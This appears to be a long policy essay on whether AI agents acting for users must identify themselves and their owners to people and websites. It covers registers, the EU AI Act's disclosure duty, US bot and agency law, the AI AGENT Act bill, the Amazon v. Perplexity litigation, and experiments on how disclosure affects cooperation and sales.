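Britain kept its register public, but publication didn't make the entries accurate. For years, Companies House, which runs the register, accepted names without checking that they belonged to real people. Identity checks became compulsory for new directors and owners only in November 2025. The US Treasury was building a confidential register for law enforcement and certain other users, but in March 2025 it exempted all domestic companies from reporting their owners.

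The Court's reasoning would probably apply to a public EU register that named individuals as the owners of agents. The intrusion could well be worse, because a company register mainly reveals what people own, while an agent's activity can reveal what they are looking for, buying or worrying about. A register that named only companies such as Operator X would be easier to defend.

Ownership of a company also changes slowly and usually leaves paperwork, but somebody can hand over control of an agent in seconds by sending another person its private key. The register would keep showing the previous owner, who might be blamed for what the agent does.

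### Drones

Drone rules come closest to the licence-plate design. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2021 Remote ID rule requires most drones to broadcast an identifier and their position by radio. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA didn't fully enforce the rule until March 2024. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can pick up the signal, but it doesn't include the owner's name, which police can request from the FAA.

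The broadcast also includes the location of the pilot's controls or the place where the drone took off. A neighbour who can't learn the pilot's name may still be able to walk over and find them. In July 2022, a federal appeals court rejected a pilot's claim that the rule amounted to an unconstitutional search. For agents, the equivalent mistake would be to hide Ana's name but reveal enough about her trip for others to identify her.

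Police forces were slow to use the system. In June 2024, the US Government Accountability Office found that the forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID, and that the FAA was still developing a tool to let them look up owners. A year later, a presidential order told the FAA to work towards giving federal, state and local agencies automated, real-time access to owners' names. Such access would turn something like escrow into a restricted register after owners had given their details. People who register agents would face the same risk, unless the law that set up the escrow made the conditions for release hard to change.

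Remote ID has the advantage that people can see drones, so if one flies over an airport without broadcasting, they have a reason to investigate. An agent without an identifier, however, may look like a person using Chrome. A drone is also a physical object that the police can seize, and its manufacturer usually builds in the transmitter. The developers of popular agents could also build in identifiers, but this wouldn't cover agents that people put together themselves.

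### Registering operators, users and copies

Disclosure rules can treat operators and their users differently. Operator X is a company with a public legal address, so naming it in a register of agents would barely affect its privacy and would give the airline somebody to contact. Ana's name could stay with Operator X or a separate custodian until a court asked for it. When people run their own agents at home, a public entry would name a private individual, so escrow suits them better, provided the custodian can pass urgent warnings to the owner without revealing the owner's name.

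Copies are harder to handle. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering every agent before deployment and recording every copy it makes. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu want a system that can handle agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and that tracks which agents descend from which. If Operator X starts thousands of copies a day, it would be cheaper to register the company once and have it keep its own list. But investigators would depend on that list, and an operator that had vanished or had something to hide wouldn't hand it over. Operators could deposit the list with the custodian at regular intervals, which would cost more but preserve the record if an operator disappeared.

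Finding the owner doesn't guarantee compensation. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. As Leibo and colleagues point out, an owner could argue in court that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. If Operator X made that argument, Ana might still have to pay for the flight, even though she would know whom to sue.

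## What does the law require agents to disclose?

Most disclosure laws that apply to AI agents are meant to stop people from mistaking a machine for a human. They do little to help a website or another agent find out who sent a visitor. The much older law of agency is more useful there, because it determines whom a contract binds when one party acts for another.

### The EU's duty to inform people

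Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins. An amending regulation that came into force on July 27 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but did not change this duty. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), indicates that the only changes to Article 50 concern codes of practice. Providers of older systems had until December 2 to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, but they got no extra time to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

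The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. Operator X sells its travel agent under its own brand, so it is the provider even though another firm built the model. It would still be the provider if it were based outside the EU but offered the agent to customers in the EU. Ana has no duty under this rule. It is less clear whether someone who builds an agent at home has one, because the Act's exemption for personal use covers people who use AI systems but not providers.

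The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on July 20, apply the duty to agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or negotiate contracts. When a provider can't predict whom its agent will meet, as is often the case, it must build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is AI wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person, including someone who works for a company. If Ana's agent emails the airline about a refund, the clerk who opens the email should see that an AI wrote it. The agent should also make clear to Ana that it is AI at key steps, such as when she authorises a purchase.

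The Commission also wants agents to disclose the person on whose behalf they are acting. This goes further than the wording of Article 50, which only requires that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission reasons that people need to know where an agent's authority comes from and who is accountable for its actions. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A company fined for withholding its customer's name could argue that the Commission had added a duty the legislature never enacted. The added disclosure also reduces people's privacy. If Ana's agent phoned a hotel just to ask about prices, it would apparently have to tell the receptionist whom it was calling for.

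Providers can choose how to tell people that they are dealing with AI. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the agent an "assistant" or adding a mark that only software can read. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with children, and the agent must say that it is AI whenever somebody asks.

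Providers don't have to tell people that they are dealing with AI when this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard that resembles the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The Commission interprets this exception as covering only cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't. People's general awareness that agents exist isn't enough, so Operator X couldn't assume that the airline's clerk would realise an email came from an agent. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as an AI undercover agent.

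The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so if Operator X had a turnover of €2 million, it could be fined at most €60,000. National authorities enforce the rule for most systems, while the EU's AI Office supervises agents whose provider also built the underlying model. Anyone who suspects a breach, including the clerk, can complain.

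### American bot laws

California's 2018 bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Whoever uses the bot can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it is a bot.

This law is much narrower than Article 50. An agent that never mentions it is AI doesn't violate the law unless someone intended to deceive. The law also defines a bot as an automated online account where a person is responsible for almost none of the activity. If Ana mostly used her frequent-flyer account herself and her agent logged in once to book a ticket, the account might not count as a bot.

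Some newer state laws apply regardless of intent. Since 2024, Utah has required businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it if the consumer asks. In some high-risk interactions, members of licensed professions, such as doctors, must disclose it without being asked. Maine's 2025 law forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless they clearly tell the consumer that it is not.

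Utah and Maine were mainly concerned with businesses that use AI to deal with their customers. Ana's agent, by contrast, works for the customer and might mislead an employee of the business.

| Law | Who has the duty | When it applies | Does it protect the clerk who reads the agent's email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The provider of the AI system | Whenever the system interacts directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | Yes |
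| California (2018) | Whoever uses the bot | When they intend to deceive somebody in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote | Only if Operator X meant to deceive the clerk |
| Utah (2024) | A business that uses generative AI in consumer transactions | When the person asks, or from the start for some professional services | Doubtful |
| Maine (2025) | A business that uses a chatbot to deal with consumers | When a reasonable consumer could think the chatbot is human | Probably not, since the clerk isn't a consumer |

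### Websites and other agents

None of these laws clearly obliges an agent to identify itself to a website or another agent. The Commission excludes exchanges between AI systems from Article 50 if their output isn't intended to reach a person. Ana's agent can therefore fill in the airline's booking form, or ask the second agent to compare fares, without disclosing anything under that article. If the comparison agent then phoned a hotel, the disclosure duty would apply to that call.

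The case for applying California's law to agents' dealings with websites looks weak. The law protects companies as well as individuals, so an airline might argue that an agent posing as an ordinary Chrome browser had misled it. But the airline would also have to show deception about the content of the communication, and a genuine booking with a valid card contains nothing false.

A disclosure designed for people may be useless to software, and vice versa. If Ana's agent signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, the airline's server can recognise Operator X, but the clerk who reads the agent's email sees no signature. A label at the top of the email informs the clerk, but the server can't verify it. The Commission suggests, as one way to inform people, that the EU's digital identity wallets and a proposed business version could hold signed attestations of an agent's identity and authority. It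 expects verifiable identification only "to the extent feasible".

Websites can demand more disclosure in their terms of use than the law requires. In its lawsuit against Perplexity, Amazon has raised the question of whether an agent's operator breaks the law by ignoring such a demand.

### Whom the booking binds

Under agency law in the United States and other common-law countries, a person who makes a contract for someone else (the principal) can generally keep the principal's identity secret, but usually becomes personally liable on the contract by doing so. The outcome depends on what the other party knew when it made the contract. The table follows the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, and assumes that Operator X is acting within the authority Ana gave it.

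| Principal | What the airline knows | Example | Whom the contract binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | That Operator X is acting for Ana | Operator X's software books a ticket in Ana's name and on her behalf | Ana and the airline |
| Partially disclosed (the Restatement's term is "unidentified") | That Operator X is acting for somebody, but not for whom | It reserves a seat for "a customer" and promises to send the name later | Ana, the airline and, unless they agree otherwise, Operator X |
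| Undisclosed | Only that it is dealing with Operator X | It buys a travel voucher through Operator X's own account, and the airline assumes the company wants it for itself | Operator X, the airline and, unless the contract excludes her, Ana |

Operator X therefore has a good reason to name its customers, even without a law that requires it. If Ana's card payment fails after a booking in which Operator X named her, the airline has to pursue Ana for the money. The airline could demand it from Operator X if Operator X had kept her existence secret.

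An operator's freedom to keep its client secret has limits. Suppose the airline has banned Ana for abusing its crew, and Operator X falsely says that it is buying for itself because it knows the airline would refuse her. The airline can cancel the contract when it finds out. The rules vary by country. In Portugal, where Ana's journey begins, an intermediary that makes a contract in its own name generally takes on the rights and obligations, and must then transfer them to its client.

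The result changes if the agent exceeds its authority, for instance by booking the wrong week. Ana may still be bound if something she did led the airline to reasonably believe she had approved the booking. A signed delegation token that permitted any date could create that belief, while one that listed her dates would help her show that the airline should have known the booking was unauthorized. If Ana isn't bound, the airline may be able to claim its losses from Operator X, which had implied it had her authority.

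In all these examples the legal agent is the company Operator X, not its software. The Restatement describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and says that a program can't be a legal agent. If Ana ran the software on her own laptop, the law would probably treat the booking as one she had made herself with a tool. She wouldn't be an undisclosed principal, because the airline would have her name, even though it wouldn't know that software had filled in the form.

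### Does the other side have to know that software is acting?

Riedl and Desai argue in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer scientists have thought carefully about how to make an agent do what its user wants, but have neglected loyalty and the position of third parties, both central to agency law. They include disclosure among the neglected issues and warn that shopping agents designed without it could have unintended effects. On this view, a developer should consider what the airline needs to know as well as what Ana wants.

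US contract law offers some support for the opposite view. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that almost every state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human reviews it. A federal law passed in 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Neither law makes the contract depend on telling the other side that software is involved. Ana's airline has her name and her payment, so it is hard to see what it loses by not knowing whether she or her agent entered the details.

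One answer is that software makes different mistakes from people. The 1999 model law already allows for this by sometimes letting an individual undo a transaction if they made an error while dealing with an electronic agent that gave them no chance to correct it. A clerk who accidentally offered Ana's agent a €3,000 refund instead of €300 might want to know that nobody at the other end would question the figure. But this is a reason to tell people they are dealing with software, which Article 50 already requires. An airline's booking system doesn't need the same protection, because the airline can program it to ask for confirmation.

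Agency law therefore gives strong reasons to disclose the principal and weaker ones to disclose the use of software. Websites that want to recognise agents mostly have other concerns, such as fraud and the cost of traffic. A duty to identify software to these websites would probably require new legislation.

### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), a U.S. Senate bill, would require AI agents to identify themselves to access large platforms. Senator Mark Warner published a draft on June 29 and introduced the bill on July 21.

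A US Senate draft bill from June would give users a right to choose an agent to shop, manage their accounts and post content for them on large online platforms. It defines these as platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms would have to provide an interface through which agents could act on the same terms as their users.

A company that offers agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents used the interface. The FTC could let companies self-certify when they register, and it or an approved certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. The FTC could remove a company from the register for breaking the rules.

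Under the draft, platforms may refuse agents whose provider hasn't registered, agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud, and agents whose users have withdrawn consent. Senator Mark Warner's office explains in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* that registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. The draft counts anyone who runs an agent for themselves as a provider. If Ana lived in the United States and ran an agent on her laptop, she would have to register with a federal agency before the agent could use the interface.

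She might avoid this by letting the agent control her browser. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill gives agents a separate interface but doesn't address agents that use a platform "as" the user. Many consumer agents already work through a browser, so the bill could leave much of the current problem unsolved unless platforms made their new interfaces more attractive.

**Duties of agents.** An agent couldn't benefit itself at its user's expense or use their data for advertising. It would have to act with reasonable care and keep real-time records of its actions that the user could see. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent would have the same duties. Ana's agent would need her approval before giving the comparison agent any of her authority. Users couldn't waive these protections,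 even by agreeing to terms of service.

The draft focuses on agents' duties to their users and includes no general requirement that agents identify themselves as AI to people or websites. Platforms would instead learn about an agent from its registration and its proof that a user had authorised it.

Platforms would have to offer access on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform with its own shopping agent would have to give competitors an equivalent interface. It could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to the cost and risk. It would also have to set privacy and security standards for agents, limited to what was reasonably necessary to address a threat, and file them with the FTC for publication. If it rejected an agent under those standards, it would have to explain why to the agent's provider and the FTC, and give the provider time (provisionally 14 days) to fix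 the problem. The provider could appeal to the FTC. This would protect agents that identify themselves from being blocked without a reason.

NIST would have 180 days to identify suitable open protocols, or to write model standards if none exist. The protocols or standards would cover ways to verify an agent's identity and registration, prove that it has been given limited authority, revoke that authority in real time, and keep records that others can audit. The deadline is tight, given that the IETF hasn't yet approved any of its proposals for agents.

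Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft bill doesn't establish when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays if an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised. The bill would have a group of federal agencies develop proposals on harm from fraud, misuse and mistakes.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) criticised the June draft on practical grounds. The bill depends on reliable records of what an agent did and why, but the technology to produce a trustworthy account of an agent's reasons doesn't exist yet. Loyalty is also hard to verify. If an agent picks a more expensive hotel, it may have misjudged its user's tastes or may be serving its provider's interests, and an outside observer can't always tell which. Goodman doesn't consider these problems fatal, because legal requirements can advance the technology if the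 government also supports research into auditing.

Goodman's other objection is that the FTC is more open to political pressure because the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), upheld the president's authority to fire commissioners of independent agencies. This matters particularly for registration, since an agency that can remove a company from the list can cut that company's agents off from every large platform that enforces the rule.

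The bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, and Warner was its only listed sponsor when it was introduced. It will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, although Warner could introduce it again.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance over legislation. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations on how to deploy agents responsibly. The framework carries no fines, but existing laws still apply to whatever an agent does.

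The framework addresses identity more directly than Article 50 does. It recommends that each agent have its own identity that it can present to its organisation, its user and other agents. That identity should be linked to somebody accountable, such as a user or a department, and the organisation should record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person. An agent shouldn't be given more permissions than the person who authorises it. Organisations should also tell users what the agent can do and which data it can access, and give them a human to contact if something goes wrong.

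If Operator X followed this advice, it could tell which instance had booked Ana's flight and on whose authority. The airline would benefit only if it could read and verify the instance's identity. The framework presents its advice on identity as interim good practice, because organisations' identity management systems were designed for people and conventional software.

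## What happens to an agent that says it is one?

Few laws require Ana's agent to identify itself to the airline's website, so Operator X can usually choose whether it does. If it does, the website may block the agent or charge for access, and the airline's staff may trust it less than they would trust Ana. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting in court since November 2025 over an agent that did not identify itself.

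### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser, in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this after the release. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Perplexity had agreed to an earlier request to stop using agents on Amazon, then started again with Comet.

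In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, that the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string identifying the Assistant. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon once identified and blocked it anyway, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string to get around the block.

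Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a customer. The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

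On March 9, 2026, a district court in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued, though the judge had indicated that it was a close call. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The ruling followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. In that case, once Facebook had told Power to stop, Power needed Facebook's permission as well as its users'. The cost of the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet easily exceeded the $5,000 threshold.

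The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it, as Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on March 17, and a three-judge panel cancelled it on August 4.

**Who accessed Amazon?** The panel concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't rule on the question of Amazon's permission. The Supreme Court has said that access means entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers exchanged data only with the user's computer, and the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon. The panel took its clearest description of this arrangement from a brief supporting Perplexity that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed jointly with Mozilla and others.

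Amazon replied that Perplexity should be responsible for what the Assistant does, because the Assistant acts autonomously and Perplexity's servers direct it. The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. In the panel's view, the user accessed Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

Earlier cases didn't settle the matter. In *Power Ventures*, the court assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook. In another case, a browser extension passively recorded what Facebook sent to its users, whereas the Assistant navigates the site. Because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, the panel resolved the doubt in Perplexity's favour. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

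Amazon's evidence of harm didn't impress the panel either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the panel considered this harm more abstract than those in earlier cases. It was unclear how far customers would hold the Assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it. Only one of the several security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

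The court did not decide whether an agent has a duty to identify itself. It mentioned the user-agent string when recounting the facts but did not rely on it in its reasoning. Under the panel's view of access, the result would have been the same even if the Assistant had identified itself on every page.

The panel also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, and didn't address whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law. It limited its decision to the evidence before it, and said Perplexity might count as accessing Amazon if different evidence showed that it had more control over the Assistant.

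This last point could matter a great deal for other agents, because many now run on their provider's computers, as Wu notes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. ChatGPT's agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. Operator X's agent also runs on Operator X's servers, which contact the airline directly, so Operator X couldn't count on the defence that worked for Perplexity.

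After the August ruling, Amazon asked the appeals court to rehear the case, and the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon says evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something the company told the judges, and that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The August ruling depended on how the Assistant communicates with Amazon, so the new evidence could also weaken that ruling if it concerns the same issue.

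### Should agents have to announce themselves?

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which tell restaurants and airlines who they are. A spokesperson quoted by Constantin said agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing, summarised by MLex (2026), that website owners are best placed to guard against agents that go wrong.

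A good argument for letting websites recognise agents is that a site can't otherwise apply even a generous policy to them, such as asking an agent to slow down or to confirm an unusually large order.

Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). Apple's Safari browser can fill in a customer's address and card number at the checkout without needing Amazon's approval. Perplexity also says that Amazon wants to protect its advertising and its own AI tools from competition (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). One of Amazon's tools, Buy for Me, makes purchases on other retailers' websites.

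Perplexity's best argument is that if a website can refuse an agent for any reason once it identifies itself, a duty to identify gives the website a veto over which tools its customers use. The website may also sell a rival tool.

Wu sides largely with Perplexity. Amazon's block left customers' passwords valid and affected only the software they had chosen, so Wu considers it a contractual restriction, not a question of hacking. Wu would presume that a provider has its user's right of access, unless it uses that access for its own purposes. Amazon would still have remedies, because its terms let it close the accounts of customers who use agents. Nothing in the record suggests it has done this to anyone using the Assistant.

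The law professor Eric Goldman is more torn in his comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Website owners need a legal right to turn visitors away to resist attacks, but Goldman expects them to claim more than they need. But Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and he asks why the law shouldn't support them.

Amazon has a better case for the power to recognise agents than for the power to refuse them. Perplexity has little reason to object to recognition except that refusal is likely to follow. The AI AGENT Act would separate the two powers on large platforms by requiring agents' providers to register and limiting the grounds on which platforms could turn their agents away.

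### When the customer bears the penalty

If the user is the one who accesses a website, the website can enforce its rules against the user. United Airlines now does something similar through its contract with passengers. *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on November 11 the airline added AI agents to the practices the contract prohibits. An agent may not make or change a booking, or buy a seat or an upgrade, even if the passenger supervises and approves each step. Agents are apparently still allowed to look up fares.

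United says it will cancel such bookings without notice. Its contract also lets it punish breaches of its rules by deleting a passenger's miles, charging them a higher fare or banning them. The contract's examples of these breaches don't include AI agents, but Rijo points out that the general wording covers them.

Suppose Ana's airline adopts the same rule. If her agent signs its requests, the airline knows she has broken the contract and can cancel her ticket. The airline may never find out about the same breach if the agent looks like Chrome. A total ban thus rewards operators who conceal their agents, and leaves passengers like Ana with the risk. She might not know about that risk unless Operator X tells her.

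### Blocked, charged or invited in

By October 2026 many businesses had taken a position on agents. Most of the examples in this table come from Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes a report by The Verge.

| Business | Treatment of agents |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab | Block agents from customers' accounts, citing security |
| Delta Air Lines | Stops agents from booking tickets for users |
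| Amazon | Blocks Muse, Meta's assistant; users report that other companies' agents can't get in either |
| Yelp | Admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme |
| Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy | Let Muse shop on their sites under partnerships with Meta |
| Shopify | Has opened its network of online shops to AI agents |

Most of these policies apply to agents in general, so they don't show that honest agents fare worse than secretive ones. Amazon says that Meta's Muse, for example, doesn't identify itself while browsing, but Amazon still detected and blocked it. In September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a message about an "unauthorized AI agent."

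A name does make an agent easier to block, though. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name ChatGPT uses when it fetches live information for someone. A rule like this affects only software that gives its real name. In September, Cloudflare, which encourages agents to sign their requests, started blocking AI agents by default on pages with advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* (2026). Search engine crawlers can still visit those pages. Ana's agent would presumably lose access to many travel blogs and review sites.

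Some businesses want agents to identify themselves so that they can charge for access. The Information's *Salesforce Customers Brace For New Fees to Use Claude in Its Apps* reported in October that Salesforce planned to make its business customers register any outside agents they use with its software, as a step towards charging for them. A fee may be reasonable if agents cost the website money. But if only registered agents pay it, the fee also gives operators a reason not to register.

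An agent can also benefit from declaring itself. Meta's partnerships with retailers depend on the retailers knowing when Muse is visiting their sites. In October, Cloudflare began scoring verified bots on whether they obey websites' rules (Rijo, 2026, *DeepSeek sets a $0.75 web search price as Cloudflare grades bots*). A good score could eventually give a website a reason to admit an agent from an unfamiliar company. For now, the big partnerships favour companies like Meta, which can offer a retailer millions of shoppers, over Operator X, which has much less to bargain with.

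Blocking agents can also hurt the business that does it. According to Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, Meta responded to the blocks by saying that a website that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer behind it. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, provide some evidence for this, finding that large publishers that blocked AI bots ended up with less traffic. Those bots collected text and didn't buy anything, so the effect on shops may be different. A shop that blocks agents could lose more than the publishers did, or its customers might come back and shop for themselves.

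Neely also mentions that anti-scraping and anti-fraud systems block some agents by accident. A reliable way for these agents to identify themselves might solve the problem.

### How people treat a partner they know is a machine

Two experiments from 2019 were the first to measure what a machine loses by disclosing that it is one. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko et al., 2019) describes an online experiment in which almost 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by betraying the other. Some participants played with a person and others with a bot, and the researchers told them either the truth or a lie about which it was.

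Bots that people believed to be human got more cooperation than real humans did. This advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot. People's initial bias against the bots didn't wear off, even though the bots kept cooperating over many rounds.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied how disclosure affects real purchases. A financial services company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, each randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot. Chatbots that didn't disclose their identity sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity at the start of the call, purchases fell by 79.7%. Customers were curt with the disclosed bot and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script.

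The drop was smaller when the chatbot disclosed later. Chatbots in the EU can no longer delay disclosure, because Article 50 requires it by the start of the interaction.

Both experiments predate today's language models, but a more recent one found a similar penalty. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play two-player games that measure fairness, trust and cooperation. In some games, ChatGPT made the other player's decisions. This resembles Ana's situation because a real person still stood to gain or lose. Participants who knew that ChatGPT was deciding were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative.

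Participants who were merely unsure whether they faced a person or ChatGPT showed no such reaction. This suggests that people penalise agents that say they are machines, but not everyone who might be one, which is a problem for anyone who wants agents to be honest voluntarily. Participants also delegated more of their own decisions to ChatGPT when the other player wouldn't find out.

Other recent studies suggest that the penalty depends on where people live and what the machine is doing. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus et al., 2025) found that people in the United States exploited cooperative machines more than cooperative humans, while people in Japan treated both about the same. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025), 1,601 Americans were shown an AI-written argument about public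 policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly all who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much the argument changed their views.

People sometimes prefer to talk to an AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those given the choice, 78% picked the AI. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews. No AI posed as a human in the experiment, so it can't show the effect of disclosure. But it does show that a large disclosure penalty isn't inevitable, at least when people have something to gain from the conversation. The penalty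 is probably close to its largest for unwanted sales calls.

None of these experiments tested a customer's agent dealing with a company's employee. The airline's clerk has a duty to answer Ana's email whoever wrote it, which might reduce the penalty. But the clerk might give a vaguer answer or leave the email until last.

### How agents treat one another

People may treat a machine differently because they expect it to reason differently, not just because they dislike it. Barak and Costa-Gomes tested this in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), using a game in which everyone picks a number and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do so, they pick zero. The same participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people, and more of them chose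 zero.

Language models make a similar adjustment. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave 28 models a version of this game over 4,200 trials and told them their opponents were humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Twenty-one of the models clearly changed their strategy depending on the description. They treated AI opponents as more rational than humans, and models like themselves as the most rational of all.

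A label can also affect how much models cooperate. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Telling the models that they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent" could raise or lower their contributions. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with false brand labels, a lead agent relied more on a risky helper, which suggests that such effects can persist in newer models.

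These are simple games, and a model that plays them differently might still compare fares the same way for everyone. But the results give Operator X a reason to test whether the comparison agent's answers change when Ana's agent says it is an AI.

### Is the lost efficiency worth it?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that society needs to decide how much efficiency it will give up for transparency. In their game, both players earn less when cooperation breaks down, so a participant who learned that a cooperative partner was a bot could earn less as a result.

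The company in the sales experiment lost about four-fifths of its sales, but this loss is harder to interpret because customers who declined the offer may have been better off without it. If people would refuse to buy once they knew the seller was a machine, sales made by hiding this depend on withholding information they care about. A company that counts all those sales as a benefit of secrecy ignores what its customers wanted.

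The customers thought the disclosed bot knew less than it did, which is a reason to give them evidence that it is competent. Their mistake does little to justify deceiving them, especially because they may have other objections to the call, such as not wanting to discuss their finances with a machine. Companies can also make disclosed agents more attractive by offering something people want, such as an immediate answer at midnight.

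The airline has a weaker claim to know that an agent is booking, since a genuine booking on its website deceives nobody. It still has good reason to ask agents to identify themselves, because that helps it prevent fraud and control traffic. It may also want to keep its direct relationship with customers, but that mostly benefits the airline, and it is less clear why Ana should lose her booking to protect that relationship.

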